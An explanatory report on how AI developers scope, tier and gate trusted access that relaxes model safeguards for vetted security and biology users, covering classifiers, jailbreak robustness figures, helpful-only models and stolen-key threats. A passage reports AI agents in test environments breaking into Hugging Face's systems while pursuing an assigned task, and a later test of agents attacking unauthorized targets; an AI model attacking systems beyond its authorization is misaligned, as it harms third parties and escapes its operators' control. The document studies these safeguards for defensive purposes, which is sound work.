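# Scoping, expiry and revocation of trusted access to unrestricted AI models

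## What an exemption from AI safeguards is

An exemption from AI safeguards is permission for a vetted user to make requests that an AI developer blocks for everyone else. The blocks cover a few areas, chiefly hacking and biology, where a good answer could help someone break into a hospital's computers or build a weapon. But security testers and virologists ask many of the same questions for their jobs. Developers therefore run trusted-access programs, in which applicants show who they are and what they work on, and the developer relaxes some of its safeguards for those it approves. Each approval is a grant, and its scope is the set of purposes, models, accounts and people it covers.

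Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of December 2026, it runs a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Its strongest model for either field is available only through those programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has a life-science program.

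### How a classifier blocks a request

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two layers of protection for its models. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it adds safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the user's input and the model's output in real time and block anything in a dangerous area. Exemptions mostly concern the classifiers.

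Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) gives the fullest description of such a safeguard. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release in June. The model's biology classifier is based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's staff write the rules, produce training examples from them, train the classifier on the examples and test it. When the classifier flags content, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. This rerouting is called the fallback. The user still gets an answer, but a less expert one, which gives a malicious user less help.

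Users need to know when a weaker model has answered, because otherwise a researcher has no reason to apply for an exemption. At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave weaker answers without notice when people asked for help building frontier language models. After an outcry in June 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog, the company apologized and promised to make the fallback visible, as it already was for cybersecurity and biology.

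Where the classifier draws its line matters more than how it is built. Biology requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between that could serve either legitimate work or serious harm. Anthropic set the line on the harmless side of the dual-use range, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are very likely benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. At Fable 5's launch, this margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic chose this deliberately, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

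Some margin would probably remain even with more time. In an experiment from the 2025 report, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce some of this wrongful blocking. That is plausible, but the experiment shows how a defense against attackers can also block students and scientists.

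The August update reduced biology fallbacks by narrowing the safety margin. Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most, and clinicians benefited somewhat. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often the classifier fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

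### Why developers exempt some people and keep the rule for the rest

A better classifier cannot fully solve the dual-use problem, because the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms as this kind of research, and Anthropic expects capable attackers to do so. When two people send the same request for opposite reasons, telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation, which vetting can collect.

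Blocking everyone makes a model less useful, though how much less depends on the user. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers passed some of the tasks to weaker models. On a scientific-research test in November, Anthropic found that the next pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, differed by only 0.7 points, which is small enough to be noise.

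Such averages understate the loss for specialists, because most tasks in a general benchmark never trigger a classifier, while a toxicologist's work may trigger one repeatedly. In protein design, for example, Anthropic had outside laboratories test Mythos 5.1's designs for binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, as many drugs do. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but a drug company using it had its research questions sent to Opus. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

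Developers also loosen the rules for everyone where they think it safe. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting any user search for software vulnerabilities. It kept rerouting requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit writing, and scanning compiled programs for flaws. An exemption is for the remaining work, where a looser public rule would help attackers about as much as defenders. As of October 2026, the safeguards on the generally available models still "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

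In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a wide release of its top cyber capabilities, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. On June 9 it released Fable 5 anyway, with classifiers that were strong but very imprecise. Exemptions manually correct for some of that imprecision.

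In 2025, Anthropic gave another reason to grant exemptions, which is that fewer people with legitimate needs have a motive to look for jailbreaks if they can apply for an exception. At the time, its classifiers covered a small set of weapons-related topics and frustrated few people. The argument is stronger now that the blocks cover the daily work of whole professions.

But the same report lists among its threats that an attacker could use an exemption, either by passing the vetting or by stealing an approved customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to the model. Anthropic called this unlikely, citing its vetting, its monitoring of exempt customers, its searches for leaked keys and the security standards it demands, but it offered no measurements. Its policy at the time also required proof that other controls gave equivalent assurance before it relaxed safeguards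 for anyone. An exemption replaces an automatic check on each request with checks on the person or organization making it. Some of those checks happen only once, before the grant begins. People change jobs afterwards, projects finish and keys leak, so a sound decision to grant access can become a bad one without anybody revisiting it.

### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

People use "unrestricted" for three different things.

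One kind of exemption gives the customer the ordinary model but relaxes the checks around it in one field by switching off some classifiers. In its Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, Anthropic adjusts its biology safeguards to suit professional research and leaves all the others in place. The model can still refuse an exempt user's requests, because its trained refusals are separate from the classifiers. The developer's usage rules also still apply. On the help page for its cyber program, Anthropic tells members that its Usage Policy "still applies in full".

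**A variant trained to refuse less.** The developer changes the model itself, not only the filters around it, so that it answers questions from one profession that the standard version would decline. A separately named model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a likely candidate, but a separate name is weak evidence, since Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Customers often cannot tell which method they have. OpenAI promises its life-science partners a "less restricted version" with more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though it still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI does not specify whether the difference comes from training or filtering.

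**No safeguards at all.** Researchers call a model without trained refusals "helpful-only". Developers use such models to measure a system's most dangerous capabilities, because a test with the safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures. Developers also use helpful-only models as a baseline for judging jailbreaks. When Anthropic gave outside testers eight questions about chemical weapons, the helpful-only answers were more detailed on average than the jailbroken ones for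 seven of the eight.

Most trusted access means relaxed classifiers or a more permissive variant of the model. Developers reserve models with no safeguards, called helpful-only models, for their own testers and a few trusted outsiders. A pharmaceutical company or security firm that joins a trusted access program should not expect to receive one. This matters for judging risk because tests of a helpful-only model show the worst that a leak of that model could do. A thief who wanted help with a biological virus would get less from a stolen cyber exemption.

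### The five questions behind every grant

However a developer relaxes its safeguards, each grant has to settle the same five points:

1. Who holds it? The holder may be a company, a team within it or one person. Independent researchers can join Anthropic's cyber program, for instance, but only at its lowest tier.
2. What is it for? Permission to analyze malware need not include permission to break into a client's network.
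3. Which model and which account does it cover? In July 2026 Anthropic required members of the cyber program to let it retain their data. API customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers, could set up a separate workspace for the exempt work.
4. Until when does it last? It may run to a fixed date, to the end of a project, or with no stated end.
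5. What ends it early? Misuse is the obvious case, but the holder may also leave the employer that applied, or a government may step in.

Developers have tended to publish more about how access begins than about how it ends. OpenAI lists criteria for admitting institutions to the life-science program, including biosafety, security controls and intended use. It promises close monitoring afterward but doesn't say how long access lasts or how it would be ended. Anthropic's 2025 report similarly has a paragraph on manual vetting and several mentions of monitoring, but doesn't state how long access lasts. Contracts may set a term privately, but outsiders can't check.

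### The main programs, 2025 to 2026

The programs grew from case-by-case exceptions into formal schemes in about a year and a half:

- May 2025: Anthropic introduced classifiers against weapons-related requests with Claude Opus 4, and exempted some customers after vetting them by hand.
- April 2026: Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gave organizations that secure critical software a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. It began with about 50 members, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The first Cyber Verification Program, which dates from about the same time, reduced the safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models.
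- June 2026: Glasswing grew to roughly 200 members. Fable 5 then brought the same class of model to the public behind classifiers, less than three months after Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.
- September 2026: Anthropic announced the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.
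- October 6, 2026: Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older cyber program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move into the least restricted one, where the company vets each member together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).
- November 2026: Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted members of the cyber and life-science programs only.

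## Limits on what the access may be used for

A developer limits an exemption by field and then by purpose. The developer might exempt a company from cybersecurity blocks, for example, but only for investigating break-ins. Software enforces the field limit fairly well because each field has its own classifiers. Under the current rules on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, even a security team in the highest tier of the cyber program is subject to the ordinary blocks on biology.

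Limits on purpose are harder to enforce than limits on the kind of work. A classifier can often recognize that a user is writing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, but it can't tell who owns the system or whether the owner agreed to the attack. Developers cover those points in contracts, so a request can pass every filter and still break the contract.

### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

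Until October 6, 2026, everyone in the Cyber Verification Program had the same level of access. Anthropic now has three tiers, which differ mainly in how aggressive the permitted work is.

The Defense Access tier is for protecting systems. Members can investigate incidents, take malware apart, write rules that detect attacks, and check whether a reported flaw is real. Companies can apply, and so can individuals such as open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Applicants verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic considers this tier enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

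Red Team Access also allows attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. It covers penetration testing, imitating the methods of known attackers, building offensive tools and developing exploits. Only organizations can apply, and they need evidence that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security program and its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A company that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf, because Anthropic wants to vet the testing firm itself.

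Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques. Applicants, even those that run a power grid, must show that they have authority to test such systems and list the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. The second requirement is a good one because it makes applicants demonstrate a need, when a famous name or an important role might otherwise have been enough.

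In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent.

Anthropic gave different examples in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email sent in September, a month before the new tiers began. It listed three things that would stay blocked: ransomware development, mass data theft, and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers from which an attacker directs hacked machines). Those are mostly techniques, while the current list consists mostly of outcomes. The change suits penetration testers, who often set up command-and-control servers during an authorized test. It is unclear whether Red Team members may now do this, though "offensive tool development" seems to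 include it. But outcomes are harder to filter, because code that will later shut down a hospital may look like any other exploit, while code for a command-and-control server is fairly recognizable.

Software enforces at least part of the boundary between tiers. In its October announcement, Anthropic described the program as offering "reduced blocking classifiers", and according to the help page, safeguards are adjusted based on the member's tier. Someone must also approve each test in advance, but Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for this and describes no check on individual tests.

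### OpenAI's tiers and contracts

OpenAI makes nearly the same main distinction. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, in June 2026 vetted defenders used GPT-5.5 with adjusted safeguards, and a smaller group doing offensive work could preview a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI reorganized this access into two tiers of its Daybreak security program. As of December 2026, Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. A slightly older version of OpenAI's help page explicitly lists exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming under Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

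Some purposes require further approval. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for authorized vulnerability research, is initially open only to selected Red customers. Defenders of critical infrastructure get their own Red group, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026).

After an account is approved, its safeguards stay in place until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a switch that is off by default, so ordinary programming on an approved account keeps the usual safeguards. This limits accidental use of the exemption, but it can't stop an approved user from turning on the switch for the wrong reason.

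How much each tier changes what a model will answer depends on which safeguard was blocking the requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models would answer advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around that model, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered through Red, completed 95.0%.

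Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference to this kind of request. The model's training still made it refuse, and only a differently trained model complied. The figures are OpenAI's own, date from August and cover only advanced requests, so they are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response. They do show that OpenAI strictly enforced the line between Blue and Red with software.

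OpenAI's contracts cover uses that its software can't check. Its cyber addendum, an extra set of terms for members, limits them to "Approved Use Cases", defined as "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Only the customer's own staff may do the work. The addendum prohibits exploitation, credential theft, moving from one hacked machine to the next, and several other things that red teams routinely do, but it allows authorized testing that doesn't enable real-world harm. In practice, whether a use is allowed depends largely on whether the target's owner gave permission, which the model can't verify. OpenAI wrote the addendum before it introduced Blue and Red, but its November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, still sent applicants to the same form.

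The addendum gives customers a financial reason to supervise their staff. A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim, and the usual caps on the customer's liability don't apply. Government customers that can't legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

OpenAI sets narrower limits for government users, who may do only defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment, or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. They may not use the access for offensive operations, phishing, improving malware, general corporate security or commercial product development. For instance, a contractor with access for defending a ministry's network may not use it to defend its own office network. OpenAI describes no technical control for distinguishing the two networks, so this limit appears to depend on the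 contract.

OpenAI lets applicants for biology access set much of the limit themselves. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allows only institutionally authorized research "described in Customer's approved application", which could include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics or supervised teaching. The research must also fit the institution's mission, and the customer must report any material change to the information in its application.

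Limiting use to what the customer's application describes looks stricter than the cyber addendum, which uses one definition for every customer, but how strict it is depends on the application's wording. "Vaccine development" covers years of work on dozens of pathogens, while "stability tests for one influenza vaccine" covers very little, and the addendum that sets this limit doesn't require that much detail. Customers therefore have an incentive to write the broad version. OpenAI can ask for more information before approval, so its reviewers can insist on a narrower description. The published terms don't indicate that, after approval, the model's safeguards are adjusted to match the application's wording.

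### Work for customers

A vetted security firm could pass its exemption on to unvetted customers by letting them use the model. Both companies try to prevent this.

By default, Anthropic allows only internal use, meaning security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal. Work for customers needs a separate approval after the firm has joined the program, and each service or product needs its own. Anthropic's rules depend on how close the customer gets to the model:

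- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool that the firm has built for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only, and it requires data retention.
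- In an unconstrained product, the customer can prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

A constrained product is probably the best technical limit either company offers on what the access is used for, because the customer has little room to ask for anything else. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a similarly constrained auditing service, based on Mythos 5, that returns only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. A patch can still help an attacker identify the flaw, but it helps much less than a working exploit would.

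The separation between internal and external work is harder to enforce for a firm's own staff. Companies that use Anthropic's developer console can confine the exemption to one workspace and keep customer traffic in another. On the cheaper Team plan, the exemption applies to every user, so the separation depends on staff following the rule. In either case, a consultant can paste a client's code into an internal workspace. Anthropic treats unapproved work for customers as grounds for removal from the program, but it can act only on violations it detects.

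OpenAI bars Daybreak members from extending their access to customers, outside users or customer-facing products. It is less clear whether a penetration-testing firm may use Daybreak on a client's network. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, which suggests that the firm may do so with the client's consent. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to "approved internal use" and sends companies with externally facing work to a separate partner program. A company announcement carried by Pipeline, a trade publication, lists "customer engagements", security products and managed services among the partners' permitted uses. A cautious testing firm would ask OpenAI before using Daybreak for client work.

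### One exploit request, tier by tier

Suppose a tester finds that a client's server runs software with a known flaw, and asks the model for a working exploit to prove that the server is at risk. The client has agreed to the test. The outcome depends on the tester's access:

| Access | Likely outcome | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public model | Blocked | The classifier sends exploit writing to a weaker model |
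| Anthropic, Defense Access | Probably blocked | Exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access for internal use | Answered, but forbidden | The terms require separate approval for client work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access with an approved managed service | Allowed | Staff must review what the client receives |
| OpenAI, standard access or Daybreak Blue | Probably blocked | Exploit development belongs to Daybreak Red |
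| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Answered | The client's authorization, and possibly partner status, make it legitimate |

Defense Access members are allowed to validate vulnerabilities, and the surest way to validate one is often to exploit it. Anthropic doesn't publish where validation ends and exploit development begins, so it is uncertain how much help a tester would get. A tester might get a harmless demonstration that the flaw exists but no code that takes over the server.

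If the client runs a power grid, the job belongs in Specialized Access. A classifier could identify such a job if the request mentioned grid equipment. But power companies also run ordinary web servers, and a request that names only the server software looks the same whether a power company or a bakery owns the server.

With Red Team Access, the managed-service approval changes whether the work is permitted but has no obvious effect on what the software will do. A tester could enter the same prompts in the same workspace before and after the approval. Anthropic may well monitor the two cases differently, but its published rules don't describe any such difference.

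### Reading purpose from a prompt

Secure.com's *What is a Cyber Verification Program (CVP)?* points out that a red teamer and a criminal can type nearly the same request. This ambiguity leads developers to vet people, and it is also the basis of the main objection to limiting access by purpose, which is that a list of permitted purposes restrains only people who would have obeyed it anyway.

One of OpenAI's examples supports the objection. To demonstrate GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, OpenAI asked four configurations of its models for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, and the other three refused. The request, as OpenAI printed it, mentioned no client, authorization or reason, so a thief could have sent the same one.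 As far as the example shows, the answer depended on the access tier and not on the purpose of the request.

The companies don't claim that they can always detect misuse. OpenAI says on its application form that it expects identity checks and questions about professional use, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk substantially but not to prevent all misuse. Anthropic's ban on stated malicious intent catches only people who disclose that intent.

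OpenAI has made progress on the related problem of keeping the model itself within bounds. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets a researcher has authorized. To test this, according to Riley, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment and surrounded it with supporting services that were deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counted as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions.

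That is a large improvement, although OpenAI modeled the test on an incident it already knew about. The improvement protects an honest researcher from an overeager agent, but does much less to stop a dishonest researcher, who supplies the list of authorized targets and can put a victim on it.

A better argument for purpose limits is that a narrow scope makes departures from it visible. If the developer can compare months of prompts with what the customer said it would do, nobody has to infer a malicious purpose from a single prompt. Anthropic relied on this idea in its September approval email, which limited the exemption to the uses the applicant had described, announced ongoing monitoring, and reserved the right to narrow or revoke the exemption if the member's activity fell outside those uses. The developer wouldn't need to prove bad intent, because any work outside the scope is a breach.

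Limiting access to a stated purpose helps expose misuse when the misuse is a different kind of work from what was approved. If a company was given access to analyze malware and one of its accounts starts producing phishing pages, a reviewer can see the mismatch without knowing anything about the employee. If the permission covered "security work" in general, the phishing pages could pass as a staff training exercise.

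Checking activity against a user's profile works badly when only the target changes. A penetration testing firm routinely writes exploits, so an exploit aimed at a company that never hired it would fit its profile. To detect this misuse, the developer would have to know which systems each of the firm's clients has opened to testing. Testing contracts normally list those systems, but Anthropic asks Red Team applicants only to show that they do authorized work, not to submit each list. The people with the most dangerous permissions are therefore the hardest to catch by this method.

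Detecting use outside the approved purpose also requires someone to review the activity. Anthropic retains most members' data for this reason and, by default, requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. It therefore doesn't yet offer the program to most customers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't support such reviews. But organizations exempt from data retention can use the program internally without it, which would make it difficult to compare their stated purpose with their actual work later. Neither company's program pages give a count of approved users caught working outside their purpose, so the argument that such use would be noticed is plausible but has no published track record.

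Developers can also base refusals on what they know about the user as well as the latest prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. This lets OpenAI restrict a user without revoking access.

Customers can also enforce limits on what the model is used for, sometimes better than the developer can. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argued that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". A customer that runs its AI agent in a closed network, connected only to the systems under test, doesn't have to trust the agent's judgment about what is in scope. Illumio sells products for dividing networks this way, so Goller has an interest in the conclusion, but OpenAI's guidance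 also recommends isolation. Isolation won't help if the customer is the one misusing the model, or if an employee copies the finished exploit onto another machine.

### Blocks on permitted work

Purpose limits also fail when safeguards block work that the grant allows. Anthropic warns members of every tier that they may face refusals and classifier blocks on allowed work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI gives several reasons why a Daybreak member might still see a safety message, including that a request is "too ambiguous to safely complete". Blocking ambiguous requests is a serious limitation for security testers, because much of their legitimate work is ambiguous.

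The best figure on how often approved users are refused comes from the August test. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only approved users could reach, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. The refusal rate in daily work was probably lower, because OpenAI picked advanced scenarios for the test. OpenAI also didn't publish how many of the refused requests were clearly within the permitted uses. No comparable figure exists for Anthropic's tiers, but the September email described such blocks as occasional.

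Reports from defenders are consistent with a widespread problem, but they don't separate approved users from everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Goller told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July break-in, and that he thought Daybreak Blue would fix this.

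OpenAI responded by training the next model to refuse less, which raised the completion rate from 57.3% to 95.0%. This helped approved researchers a great deal. But the test measured only whether the model would respond, so the change presumably helped a dishonest member, or someone using a stolen account, about as much.

Both companies let members report a wrongful block, though members should first check that they are in the approved account and that the work falls within their tier. OpenAI tells users not to include exploit targets or third parties' confidential data in the report unless it asks for them. The advice is sensible, but a penetration tester then has to argue that a request was legitimate without naming the client who authorized it.

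## Limits on models, accounts and credentials

Developers tie a grant to a model, an account or part of one, and a credential, which is the key or login that proves where a request comes from. They use these because software can recognize them, whereas it can't recognize a person's good intentions. If any of the three doesn't match, the request gets the public safeguards or an error.

### The same model or a separate one

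Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the public version of a model and the version for vetted members, share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so the two have the same knowledge and skills. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1's safeguards "more permissive" in one part of the document and says it has none in another. The first description fits better with the refusals Anthropic warns members to expect.

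Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also the same model. In most Claude apps, cyber requests flagged by Fable 5.2's safeguards go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who use the model through its API have to set up this fallback themselves.

All three of Anthropic's cyber tiers cover Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. They differ in how far they relax the models' safeguards. None of them covers Fable, so a vetted tester who leaves Fable selected presumably faces the same blocks as the public.

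The list also grows automatically, because the program covers future models. A company that passed vetting in October for Mythos 5.1 apparently got Mythos 5.2 in November under the same grant. Anthropic reported that the older model scored 78.3% and the newer one 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. The grant therefore came to cover a more capable model within weeks, without requiring another review of the company. Defenders don't have to reapply for each release, but the October reviewer was approving access to models that didn't exist yet.

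OpenAI decides model by model. It also trains separate models for security work, which Anthropic doesn't do with Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* announced a limited preview of one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol with further training. As of December 2026, the Daybreak tiers change the following:

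| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, except in workspaces approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |
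| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Only for customers who already had it |

A Blue member usually has to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. This is a drawback for a malware analyst, who may want both, but it lets OpenAI decide about each new model before extending the exemption to it. A grant for a specialized model also can't last longer than the model itself. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027.

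### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI divides access even more finely in biology. Scientists use its GPT-Rosalind family of models to analyze genomes, search the literature and plan experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as interpreting protocols and writing analysis code, and uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

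Approval for Discovery doesn't carry over to Research, the frontier tier. Each tier has its own models and biological safeguards, and OpenAI reviews the application to decide which tier an organization qualifies for. Moving up requires another review because the reviewer who approved a company for everyday analysis may not have considered whether it should have the frontier tier. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, even though it is the less powerful tier. It gives no reason, but it may do this because it examined Discovery users less closely when they applied.

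Approval also depends on how the customer reaches the model. A company approved to use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT needs separate approval to use it through the API, and API approval for one Rosalind model doesn't automatically include GPT-6 Rosalind. In OpenAI's cyber program, by contrast, a single organizational approval for Daybreak covers both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may require separate API approval for Rosalind because software connected to the API can send thousands of requests with no scientist reading the answers.

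Suppose a drug company has Discovery in ChatGPT and wants to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research in its own laboratory software. It has to pass the Research review, get approval for its API account, and confirm that the approval covers the GPT-6 model. A verified owner or admin then has to accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorize activation. Finally, someone has to add the scientists and check that they can access the right project. The company may then use the model only for internal tools.

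In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research starts with a two-week "Admin Preview", during which it is off by default, even for organizations that already have Research approval. Administrators can turn it on for approved Research users during the preview and decide who will have it afterward. This gives them time to set up permissions before users can select a more capable biology model. OpenAI doesn't specify what happens after two weeks if administrators have changed nothing.

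Approval for one university laboratory doesn't cover other laboratories or departments, even if their members have email addresses from the same university. The academic plan for labs at US universities doesn't include the API, so students in those labs can't build GPT-Rosalind into an automated pipeline.

### Turning on Anthropic's cyber access

Approval for Anthropic's cyber program doesn't switch anything on for most business customers. Anthropic issues the grant to the organization, and an administrator then has to assign it to particular people. In the Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the API, the administrator assigns it to a workspace. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes these as divisions of an account, each with its own members, keys and spending limits. Setup goes as follows:

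1. An admin creates a workspace or picks an existing one. It can't be the default workspace that every organization has. Anthropic doesn't explain this rule, but every automated account in the organization belongs to the default workspace, so a grant placed there would reach all of them.
2. The admin adds only the people who need the exemption.
3. On the Programs page, the admin selects the approved tier and turns on access for the workspace.
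4. The Console lists any requirement the workspace doesn't meet, such as a rule about keys, and the admin fixes it. The workspace stays inactive until then.
5. The admin checks the page's count of active workspaces.

Only admins and owners can see or manage grants, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. On the Enterprise plan, an owner instead attaches the grant to a custom role (a set of permissions the company defines) and links that role to the groups that need it. The built-in roles don't include the grant, so a security engineer with only the standard "member" role doesn't receive it.

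A company with more than one tier is supposed to keep each tier in its own workspace or role. Anthropic recommends Red Team Access for testers, Specialized Access for the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, Defense Access for the rest of the security staff, and no grant for everyone else.

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. Defense Access has no default limit. In the two capped tiers, every admin of the organization counts toward the limit, including admins who never test anything. This makes sense because, according to Anthropic's instructions for managing workspaces, people with the Admin or Billing role automatically have permissions on all workspaces and cannot be removed from individual ones.

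If the organization goes over its limit, every workspace loses the exemption until the count comes down. For example, a company with 20 testers in Specialized Access and five admins who aren't testers has used all 25 seats. If the finance department makes one more person an admin, the count reaches 26 and all 20 testers lose their access, possibly in the middle of a test.

Blocking only the newest user would be gentler, but the harsher rule gives companies a reason to have few admins. This helps security because a thief who takes over an admin's account can reach every workspace. The cap limits only the number of people with access. Red Team and Specialized members may add only people from the team they named in their application, but Anthropic describes no automatic check of the names.

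### From API keys to identity tokens

A workspace keeps out colleagues who aren't members, but software usually gets access with an API key, and anyone who copies the key can use it too. Keys leak in ordinary ways, such as when a programmer publishes code that still contains one. Developers can limit the damage by making keys expire sooner.

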